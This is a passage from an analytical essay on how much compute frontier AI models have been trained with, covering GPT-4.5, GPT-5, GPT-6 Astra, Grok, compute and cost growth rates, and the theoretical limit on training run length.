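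GPT-5 appeared 2.4 years after GPT-4, so using a hundred times as much training compute would have required growth of 6.8x a year. Transformer calculated that a hundredfold larger run of similar length would need around 800,000 H100s, based on GPT-4's reported use of 25,000 A100s and an H100 being about three times as good. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (AI chips) at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about half the compute of the hundredfold step, would have taken at least 200,000 chips and probably more. It would have occupied around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which You called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them for experiments and for serving customers.

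### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published the figure for either model. Before GPT-5 came out, outsiders expected another huge training run. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* put the cost of training at about $40,000 for GPT-2, $4 million for GPT-3 and $100 million for GPT-4, and cited an "extremely unreliable" estimate of $2.5 billion for GPT-5.

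The reason is how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI says that until recently, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed the methods behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. With these methods, tripling the compute for post-training improved a model at least as much as tripling it for pre-training.

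Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a budget of $200 million for pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million for post-training it. Tripling the pre-training budget would cost an extra $400 million, while tripling the post-training budget would cost an extra $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that a model trained with the new methods could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Matching GPT-4.5 would then cost $20 million for pre-training and $2 million for post-training, or $22 million in total instead of $202 million.

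The ratio matters more here than the dollar amounts. Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 actually cost somewhat less than xAI's Grok 4, which it estimates at around $500 million. It also warns that its estimate of a tenfold saving is based on limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

This explains how OpenAI could get a better model with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or keep post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute. Epoch AI argues that post-training was hard to scale up. Developers have to test many variants, and in each test the model has to attempt many tasks, which takes more time and compute when the model is large. They also need good tasks and data, which take time to design and collect. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI took a smaller model and scaled its post-training as far as time, data and compute for experiments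 allowed.

Competition left OpenAI little time. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to build that model, but it disappointed. As tmychow notes, it scored below o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was 50 times cheaper, and OpenAI announced only a month and a half after the release that it would retire GPT-4.5. OpenAI may also have chosen a smaller GPT-5 because it would cost less to run. Epoch AI gives this less weight, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model to imitate it.

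GPT-4.5's poor reception led some to conclude that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. tmychow tested this with Meta's Llama 3 family, eight models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months of each other, so their methods should be similar and compute should explain most of the differences in performance. When tmychow extended the curve relating pre-training compute to performance, GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted, or better. This suggests that pre-training still worked, and that OpenAI chose a smaller run because it could improve its models at lower cost in other ways. However, the test relies on the unsupported figure that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4. If it used 19 times as much, it may have fallen short of the curve.

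Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more total compute, including experiments, to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. It estimates that the company's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### The forecast for GPT-6 and what came of it

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the next flagship would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small share of the total. One estimate was that post-training compute grew tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months. Tripling it from there would double the compute for the whole run. Epoch AI thought post-training could not keep growing this fast for much more than a year,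 after which developers would have to make their training runs larger again. OpenAI was also about to have many more chips. Epoch AI cautioned that good training data or tasks for reinforcement learning might run short, and that a return to the old growth rate might not last long.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The launch post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training" but gives no figure for compute. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the model's size, but said its training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest ever. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, according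 to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under the EU's AI Act, states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which suggests a new pre-training run. The filing puts the text data at more than 10 trillion tokens, the form's highest bracket. GPT-4 would fall into the same bracket if the figure of 13 trillion training tokens is correct.

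An estimate of Astra's compute therefore has to start from the hardware. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that 3.7 million GB200 chips (the Grace Blackwell generation) could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. In the same time, 100,000 of them would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The calculation uses a chip speed that matches 8-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit arithmetic would halve both totals.

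The length of the run is unclear. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) says 90 to 120 days but gives no source. Its cost estimate of $500 million to $1 billion multiplies that duration by the number of chips and an hourly price, so it isn't independent evidence for the duration. *GPT 6*, a commentator's data sheet, puts pre-training between about January and July 2026. If exactly 100,000 chips worked on Astra throughout, a 90-day run in 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation would use 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a six-month run in 8-bit at 50% would use 4 × 10²⁷.

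The lowest of these estimates is above the highest for GPT-4.5, so Epoch AI's forecast was very probably right. In an earlier comment to Transformer, You also said he expected no new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. Astra may have reached that level sooner, but the hardware estimate includes post-training, so pre-training alone could have used less.

Astra used about 67 times as much training compute as GPT-4 (range 30x to 200x), so unlike GPT-5, it was roughly a hundredfold step up from GPT-4. It came 3.5 years after GPT-4, which gives growth of 3.4x a year (2.7x to 4.6x). The central estimate is below the 4.5x a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the top of the range is slightly above it.

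Huang expects the next run to use 400,000 GPUs, which would be about four times Astra's compute if the chips and duration stayed the same. Infobae gives no date for the run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* already listed a test of GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November 2026, but a new version number doesn't necessarily mean a new pre-training run.

### Weaknesses of the series

With so few models, one wrong estimate can change how much growth appears to have slowed. An error in GPT-4's compute has an especially large effect because it moves the growth rates before and after GPT-4 in opposite directions. If GPT-4.5 took 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth slowed only from 4.2x to 3.6x a year if GPT-4 took 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but from 4.8x to 3.0x if GPT-4 took 2.5 × 10²⁵.

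Release dates also don't reliably show when OpenAI trained the models. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, seven months before its release. If we guess that GPT-3 and GPT-4.5 each finished training three months before release, compute grew 5.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 2.7x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, a sharper slowdown than the table shows. The gap between training and release was much shorter for Astra, since OpenAI lists training data collected as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release. From the end of GPT-4's training to August 2026, compute grew about 2.9x a year.

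The fast growth before GPT-3 partly reflects language models catching up with the frontier. When GPT-2 appeared, the record for training compute in Epoch AI's list of notable models was between 6.6 × 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, roughly seven to ten times GPT-2's compute. GPT-3 used 31 to 48 times as much compute as that record, but 310 times as much as GPT-2. Under OpenAI's original estimate of AlphaGo Zero's compute, the record only doubled between GPT-2 and GPT-3, so nearly all of GPT-3's increase over GPT-2 was catching up. The growth rates after GPT-3 are therefore better evidence of whether the frontier slowed.

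The version numbers are a marketing choice. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, the step up in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been about 10x. Under the old pattern, a model called GPT-6 would have used 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is around 150 times the estimate for Astra.

The table also leaves out the models between the main releases. Epoch AI estimates from test scores that GPT-4 Turbo used 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-4o used 3.8 × 10²⁵, so OpenAI's released models used at most about twice GPT-4's compute for nearly two years. tmychow points out that they were also smaller than GPT-4, but a smaller model can use as much compute if it trains on more text. The growth of 3.2x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 therefore averages a long plateau and one jump. The frontier could still have grown during that plateau if another company trained models with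 more compute.

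## Has growth slowed again since GPT-4?

OpenAI's released models stayed within about twice GPT-4's training compute until early 2025, but the industry record kept rising. Google's Gemini Ultra raised it in December 2023. In February 2025, Elon Musk's xAI raised it another ninefold with Grok 3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The record grew almost exactly 5x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 3, so any slowdown in its growth came after Grok 3.

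The table compares the largest training compute estimates since GPT-4 with two trend lines, both starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in March 2023. One grows 4.2x a year, the rate Sevilla and Roldán found for the whole frontier after 2018. The other grows 5x a year, Epoch AI's rate for the largest language models since 2020. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* recommended 4x to 5x a year as the baseline for future growth, before accounting for bottlenecks. The figures for the two 2026 models are much less certain than the one for Grok 3.

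| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Line at 4.2x a year | Line at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 8.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ (a guess, pre-training only) | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁷ |
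| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9 × 10²⁶ or 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 5.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Trend lines only | December 2026 | – | about 4 × 10²⁷ | about 8 × 10²⁷ |

### One company's lead

Epoch AI bases its compute estimate for Grok 3 on the training time, the available hardware, and public statements by xAI and Musk, and grades the estimate as high-precision. In autumn 2025 Transformer mentioned suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, but called them dubious and cited other estimates closer to 10²⁶.

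Grok 4's training compute is about 10% higher than Grok 3's. That difference is smaller than the likely error in either figure, so the record for training compute may not have risen between February and July 2025.

Until then, only xAI had kept the frontier on its old trend. Excluding the two Grok models, the largest estimate from mid-2025 is Epoch AI's 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which Epoch rates as speculative. Growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4 would be about 2.5x a year. If GPT-4.5 took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate based on its likely hardware, growth from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would be 3.2x a year. So growth had probably slowed for most leading companies before Grok 3 appeared.

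### The test for December 2026

A summary of Epoch AI's findings, which links to polling data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If that were still true in December, the frontier would be at about an eighth of the 4.2x line and a sixteenth of the 5x line. But parts of the summary are out of date. It puts the largest data centre at 700,000 H100-equivalents, whereas Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard lists one with 1.5 million. A run also counts as known only if someone has published enough information to estimate its compute.

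GPT-6 Astra probably used more training compute than Grok 4. The hardware estimate was 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with a range from 6 × 10²⁶ to 4 × 10²⁷. The New York Times published a lower figure in October 2026, about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), which draws on the article, gives it as "nearly an octillion" calculations, fifty million times the 18 quintillion for GPT-1. The newspaper may have counted differently, since its GPT-1 figure is about a quarter of the rough estimate of 7 × 10¹⁹ given earlier.

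The central hardware estimate puts Astra's training compute at slightly under half of the 4.2x line on its release date, and a quarter of the 5x line. The top of the estimate's range is above the 4.2x line but below the 5x line.

The figure for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, comes from Nesov's LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). Nesov worked out how large a model companies could serve at an acceptable speed, given the memory in each generation of server racks, and how much compute they would have available to train it. For 2026, this gave a model with 10 trillion parameters, 1.3 trillion of them active, pre-trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By the usual formula, that means about 170 trillion training tokens. Nesov guessed that Mythos 5 was probably such a model.

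This is an estimate of what Anthropic could have trained, and it is hard to reconcile with another of Nesov's guesses. In the comments on the post, Nesov writes that Mythos 5 probably took no more than four times the pre-training compute of Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI's estimate for Opus 4 would put that limit at 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Both guesses can be right only if Opus 4 used more than twice the compute that Epoch AI estimates.

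Even less evidence is available for Grok 5. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large it Could Redefine Who* (2026) reports claims from social media that the model has 6 trillion parameters and that xAI was training it on 200,000 GPUs. If those were H100s running for 90 days at 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the total would be 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the same as Grok 3. A new record would require a longer run, newer chips or 8-bit arithmetic. Musk first promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025 and later for the first quarter of 2026. No comparable estimate seems to exist for Google's Gemini 4.

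An undisclosed model could be larger than any of these, but the available hardware limits how much larger. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's dashboard is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to xAI, now called SpaceXAI. In 90 days at 30% utilisation, all of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic or 7 × 10²⁷ in 8-bit. A model on the 5x line in December would need more than that, though a single site could train one on the 4.2x line. A company could train for longer or link several sites, but it is unlikely that any company has kept up with 5x a year without disclosing it.

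From GPT-4 to Astra, growth averages 3.0x a year with the Times figure and 3.4x with the hardware estimate. From Grok 3 to Astra, it averages only 1.6x and 2.1x respectively, though the top of Astra's range would give 4.1x. The rates since Grok 3 exaggerate the slowdown because they start from an unusually large model, as rates measured from AlphaGo Zero do for the years after 2017. The average since GPT-4 is fairer and suggests a moderate slowdown.

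### Does the 5x trend include 2026?

Epoch AI's dashboard still showed growth of 5x a year in November 2026, but that figure is probably based mostly on models released by the end of 2025. The dashboard also puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold, which would take 5.7 years at 5x a year. A trend line starting in January 2020 would therefore end around September 2025. If it had continued to November 2026, the increase would have been about 60,000-fold. The 10,000 is a round number, but even a 20,000-fold increase would extend the line only to early 2026.

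Including 2026 might not have changed the figure much, because a fit over nearly seven years responds slowly to a change in the last two. If training compute had grown 5x a year until the end of 2024 and 3x a year afterwards, the average since 2020 would still be about 4.4x, which is within the 90% interval of 4x to 6x that Epoch AI gives for its trend.

Missing estimates add to the problem. Epoch AI aims to add major models to its database within two weeks of release, but its charts of training compute can show only models with a compute estimate. Its method of estimating compute from test scores doesn't work for reasoning models, which now include most leading systems. Epoch AI updated the database on 24 November 2026, but none of the posts listed as its latest work in early December gave a new estimate for the largest training run.

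Averaging the compute of the five largest models can also hide a slowdown at the top, because the average keeps rising while other models catch up. When GPT-4 appeared, the next four were Google's PaLM models, which used 2.5 to 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025, the fifth-largest model in Epoch AI's list had used 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute for the fifth-largest model had grown nearly 4x a year, but it was still only 2.4 times what GPT-4 had used more than two years earlier.

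### The best models and the largest models

The slowdown was much clearer among the best-performing models. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. A threefold increase over two and a half years is only 1.6x a year. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest models still grew 5x a year over the same period, and said the rates differed because the largest models were often not the best.

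Its example was Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which it said had used more than three times GPT-4's training compute without clearly beating the competition. But Epoch AI's own preliminary estimate for Behemoth is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, only 2.5 times GPT-4's. Grok 4 is a better example. According to Transformer, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it didn't seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Lohn, whose regression showed the earlier break in the trend, told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result".

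The number of parameters also fell. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, GPT-4o about 200 billion and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. Erdil inferred the sizes of the two newer models from their price and speed, since smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil thought the estimate for GPT-4o could easily be off by a factor of two.

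Models shrank partly for reasons that had little to do with how much compute companies could afford. Demand jumped after ChatGPT, so the cost of running a model mattered more, which made training a smaller model on more text worthwhile. Research published in 2022 had also shown that earlier models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. Reasoning models made cheap generation even more valuable because they may write ten hidden tokens for every visible one.

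Smaller models are weak evidence of smaller training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has less than a quarter of GPT-4's parameters, but Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly twice as much as GPT-4. Llama uses all its parameters on every token, whereas GPT-4 reportedly used only 280 billion.

Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, and gave an 80% chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. The companies have not published the parameter counts needed to check this. But the compute used to train the best-performing models does seem to have recovered. In November 2026, the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.2 builds on the original Astra run, it used at least 40 times as much compute as GPT-4, by central estimates. Most of the best models a year earlier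 had used less than three times as much as GPT-4.

### What counts as training compute now

Until 2024, pre-training accounted for nearly all of a language model's training compute, so how one counted the rest hardly mattered. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share, what one counts can change the total substantially.

Reinforcement learning uses compute both to generate a model's attempts and to train on them. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation is a quarter of the total, excluding any reference copy of the model. If the developer keeps only one attempt in five, the model generates five tokens for each one it trains on. Generation then takes ten of every sixteen operations, so an estimate that counts only the training operations would miss most of the compute.

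Generation also uses chips less efficiently. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and as Nesov explains, the speed of a large model depends mainly on how fast the chips can read its parameters from memory. Much of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. The usual assumption of 30–50% utilisation may therefore be too high for a run with a lot of reinforcement learning.

The hardware estimate for Astra assumes 30% utilisation throughout. If half of the chip time went to generation at 10% utilisation, the average would be 20% and the total would fall from 1.4 × 10²⁷ to about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This happens to match the Times figure, but the 10% is only an illustration. Brockman also said in the Stratechery interview that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but he didn't say what share.

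Axios reports that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, a first for OpenAI. Estimates of Astra's total compute leave out the compute those models used, unless they ran on the same 100,000 chips.

The gap can be wider when a large model generates the training data for a smaller one. If the large model has ten times as many active parameters, generating each token takes 20 operations per parameter of the small model, while training the small model on that token takes only six. The final training run would then account for less than a quarter of the combined 26 operations. Erdil compares such synthetic data to the games that AlphaGo played against itself. Those games may also be why the estimates for AlphaGo Zero differ so widely.

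Outsiders often can't tell whether a larger model was used to train a smaller one. Erdil thought both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably learned from larger models. But Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model".

Companies also build several releases on the same base model. Nesov suspects that o3 and later GPT-5.1 were built on GPT-4o's base model. If so, GPT-5.1's training compute could mean either its new post-training alone or all the training since the start of GPT-4o. Epoch AI's projections count a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, count once. This avoids double counting, but a company could keep adding compute to an old base model without producing a new entry in the data.

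These problems affect even a simple forecasting question. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. The organisers will decide the outcome from developers' statements or, if there are none, from Epoch AI's estimates. If Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates by then, the organisers will consult experts. Astra may already have crossed the threshold, but it is so close that the answer could depend on the assumed utilisation.

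### A pause or the end of pre-training?

In autumn 2024, press reports claimed that larger pre-training runs no longer brought sufficient gains. GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm them a few months later. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. GPT-5 then used less compute than GPT-4.5, and Grok 4 used more than its rivals without outperforming them. On this view, companies stopped making their runs larger because they had learned that the gains were no longer worth it.

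Transformer argued that this was a pause with two temporary causes: a shortage of chips, and reasoning methods that gave companies a cheaper way to improve their models. OpenAI could not easily set aside half its chips for one run when, by one estimate, serving users took 44% of its compute. At the time, only xAI's Colossus was thought to be large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at a single site, so other companies would have had to link several data centres and accept lower efficiency. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people were declaring pre-training over before the new data centres were in use.

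The second cause should also wear off. Reasoning methods at first gave large gains for little compute because companies had barely scaled them up. As companies scale them further, each new gain needs a larger multiple of compute, as it long has in pre-training. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief, expected companies to return to larger pre-training runs once that happened. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he treats scaled pre-training and reasoning as complements that will both last.

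If pre-training had run its course, companies with far more chips should still have trained their best models with modest runs. OpenAI instead made Astra its largest run ever, and in the launch post it credited large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. This is good evidence against a complete halt, but weaker evidence about pre-training itself, because OpenAI has not said how it divided the compute between the two. Grok 4's mediocre showing is also largely inconclusive, since Transformer reports that some people blamed it on xAI's weaker algorithms.

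If growth only paused, compute should also partly catch up afterwards. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while the growth of training compute slowed, and wrote that this growth could "come back with a vengeance". Astra did not fully catch up. If the 400,000 GPUs that PC Gamer reports for the next run mean 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the hardware estimate for Astra, that model would have to appear by about February 2027 to be back on the 4.2x line. A model of that size is already too late for the 5x line.

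Nesov expects growth to recover and then slow again. The post projects pre-training runs of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10²⁹ in 2031. Starting from 1.3 × 10²⁷ in 2026, compute would grow about 3.9x a year until 2028 and then 2.2x a year until 2031.

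## What drove the growth, and which drivers are reaching their limits?

The hardware formula calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the training time, so the growth rates of these factors also multiply. Epoch AI estimated growth rates for models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest at release. In the table, each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its rate divided by the sum of the logarithms of the three rates shown.

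| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x | – |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6x a year, because Epoch AI doesn't know every factor for every model. For the models where it knows all three, the product grew 4.3x a year, close to the direct measurement. Epoch AI left out utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models, in which utilisation rose about 1.1x a year. Utilisation can't add much growth in the long run, since large runs already achieve 30–50% and the maximum is 100%.

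Training compute increased 67-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in large part because the training run was longer. GPT-3 trained for about two weeks, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days. The longer run accounts for a factor of about 7, and more and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 10.

### Money and what it buys

The same growth can also be split into spending and price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys:

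training compute = cost of the run × compute per dollar

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). They defined a run's cost as the energy it used plus the value its hardware lost during training. The hardware keeps most of its value after the run, so this cost is far below the purchase price. They estimated that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train, on hardware that cost $800 million to buy.

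Other ways of measuring cost give similar growth. Costs based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, but grew 2.6x a year. The purchase price of the hardware grew 2.5x a year. Without the models trained on TPUs, cost growth rises to 2.9x a year. Google didn't sell its TPUs, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost.

These rates fit Epoch AI's breakdown. If the number of chips grows 1.69x a year and training time grows 1.53x, chip-hours grow 2.6x, about as fast as the cost. The price of an hour on a frontier chip therefore stayed roughly the same while the chips became faster.

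Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard puts growth in training costs higher, at 3.5x a year. It gives no method for this figure, but part of the difference probably comes from the models and years covered. Cottier and colleagues included models of every kind through the end of 2023, whereas the dashboard focuses on language models since 2020. Their estimates also show fast growth early in the dashboard's period, with the hardware cost of developing a model, including experiments, rising 3.0x a year from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4.

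The cost trend also depends on AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive run of 2017. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it cost $600,000, while the outside estimate mentioned earlier was $35 million. If the higher figure is right, the record cost hardly grew between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4.

Since GPT-4, costs seem to have grown more slowly than 3.5x a year. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's database to chart the cost of the most expensive training run to date, and shows that it rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. That is about 2.0x a year, whereas growth of 3.5x a year would have raised the cost 65-fold. But the chart can include only models with a cost estimate. If the most recent record on it is Grok 4, from July 2025, costs grew 2.7x a year up to that point.

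The performance per dollar of AI chips improves in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that, for the chips sold each quarter, it grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation (36% to 66%). It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The long-run rate is similar, at about 1.5x a year. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but delivers about 200 times the performance. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which covers hardware but not changes in which chips buyers chose, was 1.35x a year.

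Multiplying the dashboard's 3.5x growth in spending by 1.49x gives 5.2x, close to its 5x growth in training compute. This match is only weak evidence that the figures are right, because Epoch AI may have calculated the 3.5x from the other two rates. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in compute.

The rates in the 2024 paper don't fit together as well. Cottier and colleagues assumed that price-performance grew about 1.38x a year. Combined with 2.4x cost growth, that means compute grew only 3.3x a year, well below the 4.2x that Epoch AI found for frontier compute after 2018. One reason is that the 1.38x applies to 32-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out the extra computation per dollar gained by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

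### How long a run can usefully last

Training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4x (1.3x to 1.5x) a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, based on 38 models. But very long runs are a poor use of money, because a run that starts later can use better chips and methods.

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out where the limit lies. Suppose a company wants to finish a model by date *T* and has to choose a starting date *S*. If price-performance starts at H₀ and grows at a continuous rate *g*, the compute per dollar by the deadline is:

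F(S) = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

A later start makes the middle term larger and the last term smaller. Setting the derivative with respect to *S* to zero gives g × (T − S) = 1, so the best length for the run is:

T − S = 1 ÷ g

Starting a nine-month run one month later, with the same deadline, removes a ninth of its training time, or about 11%. If chips and methods together improve enough in that month to more than make up for the lost time, the later run achieves more. The same delay removes a third of a three-month run's training time, which is more than a month of improvement can make up for.

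Here *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Sevilla and colleagues used 0.281 for hardware, which is growth of 1.32x a year and gives a limit of 3.6 years. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that need less compute for the same performance, shortens the limit a lot, because a run is largely tied to the methods it started with. Epoch AI's newer calculation uses 3x a year for algorithmic progress and 1.35x for hardware:

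12 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) = 8.6 months

The 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of that uncertainty comes from the rate of algorithmic progress, which could be from 2x to 6x a year. The 2022 article assumed only 1.7x a year, based on image recognition data, and estimated 1.2 years.

If training runs keep lengthening at 1.4x a year, they will reach the limit around May 2027, though the uncertainty interval for that date runs from August 2025 to September 2029. OpenAI's largest runs have probably lengthened more slowly. GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022 after roughly 95 days. At 1.4x a year, Astra's run four years later would have taken about a year, but the available estimates of its length range from 90 days to six months.

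#### Do developers really plan this way?

The LessWrong post *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, which came out of a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory on 95 past runs. On average, developers used chips that were 2.5 years old and had about half the price-performance of the best available. In nearly every year, longer runs did not use worse hardware than shorter ones, although the theory predicts they would.

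The post also points out that new chips come out only every one to two years, so a short delay usually brings no better hardware. A company can also keep using its chips after the run, so buying many of them for a short run is less wasteful. The post concludes that developers do not choose the length of their runs as the theory assumes, but that the theory's upper limits on run length are still plausible. The longest run in the data took six months.

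Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that the limit would hold even if companies did not plan this way. If many companies start runs at different times, the largest model released in a given quarter will tend to come from the run closest to the best length. In a later comment under the post, a member of Epoch AI wrote that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a delayed release, but still expected a limit of about a year.

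The criticism casts more doubt on the exact figure of 8.6 months than on the existence of a limit. Companies also have two other reasons to keep runs short, which are competition and the risk of committing a cluster for a year to a design that may disappoint. Both could stop runs from getting longer before they reach the calculated limit.

#### Ways around the limit

A company could make up for the lost growth in training time with larger clusters. If runs stopped getting longer, the combined speed of the chips in a run would have to grow 5x a year, instead of about 3.6x, to keep training compute growing 5x a year. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is only 3.3x a year. Companies can also link several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* says GPT-4.5 and Gemini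 2.5 Pro were trained this way.

Adding chips during a run raises the limit on its length, but less so when algorithms improve quickly. Without this option, growing budgets are a further reason to wait, and the limit in the 2022 article falls to 6.5 months. If the company can add chips as money comes in, the limit rises to 10.2 months, a case that Sevilla and colleagues added in May 2026. That figure assumes the older, slower rate of algorithmic progress. With 3x for algorithms, 1.35x for hardware and 2.5x for hardware spending, the same equation gives about seven months. The later chips provide much of the compute in such a run, so starting late loses little compute and gains better methods.

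Updating one model continuously could raise the limit more. If developers could adopt every new method without starting again, only hardware progress, at 1.35x a year, would give them a reason to wait, and the limit would be 3.3 years. Companies already do some of this when they build several releases on one base model. However, some choices, such as the size of the network, are hard to change partway through, so developers would still have some reason to start again.

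### Gains that run out

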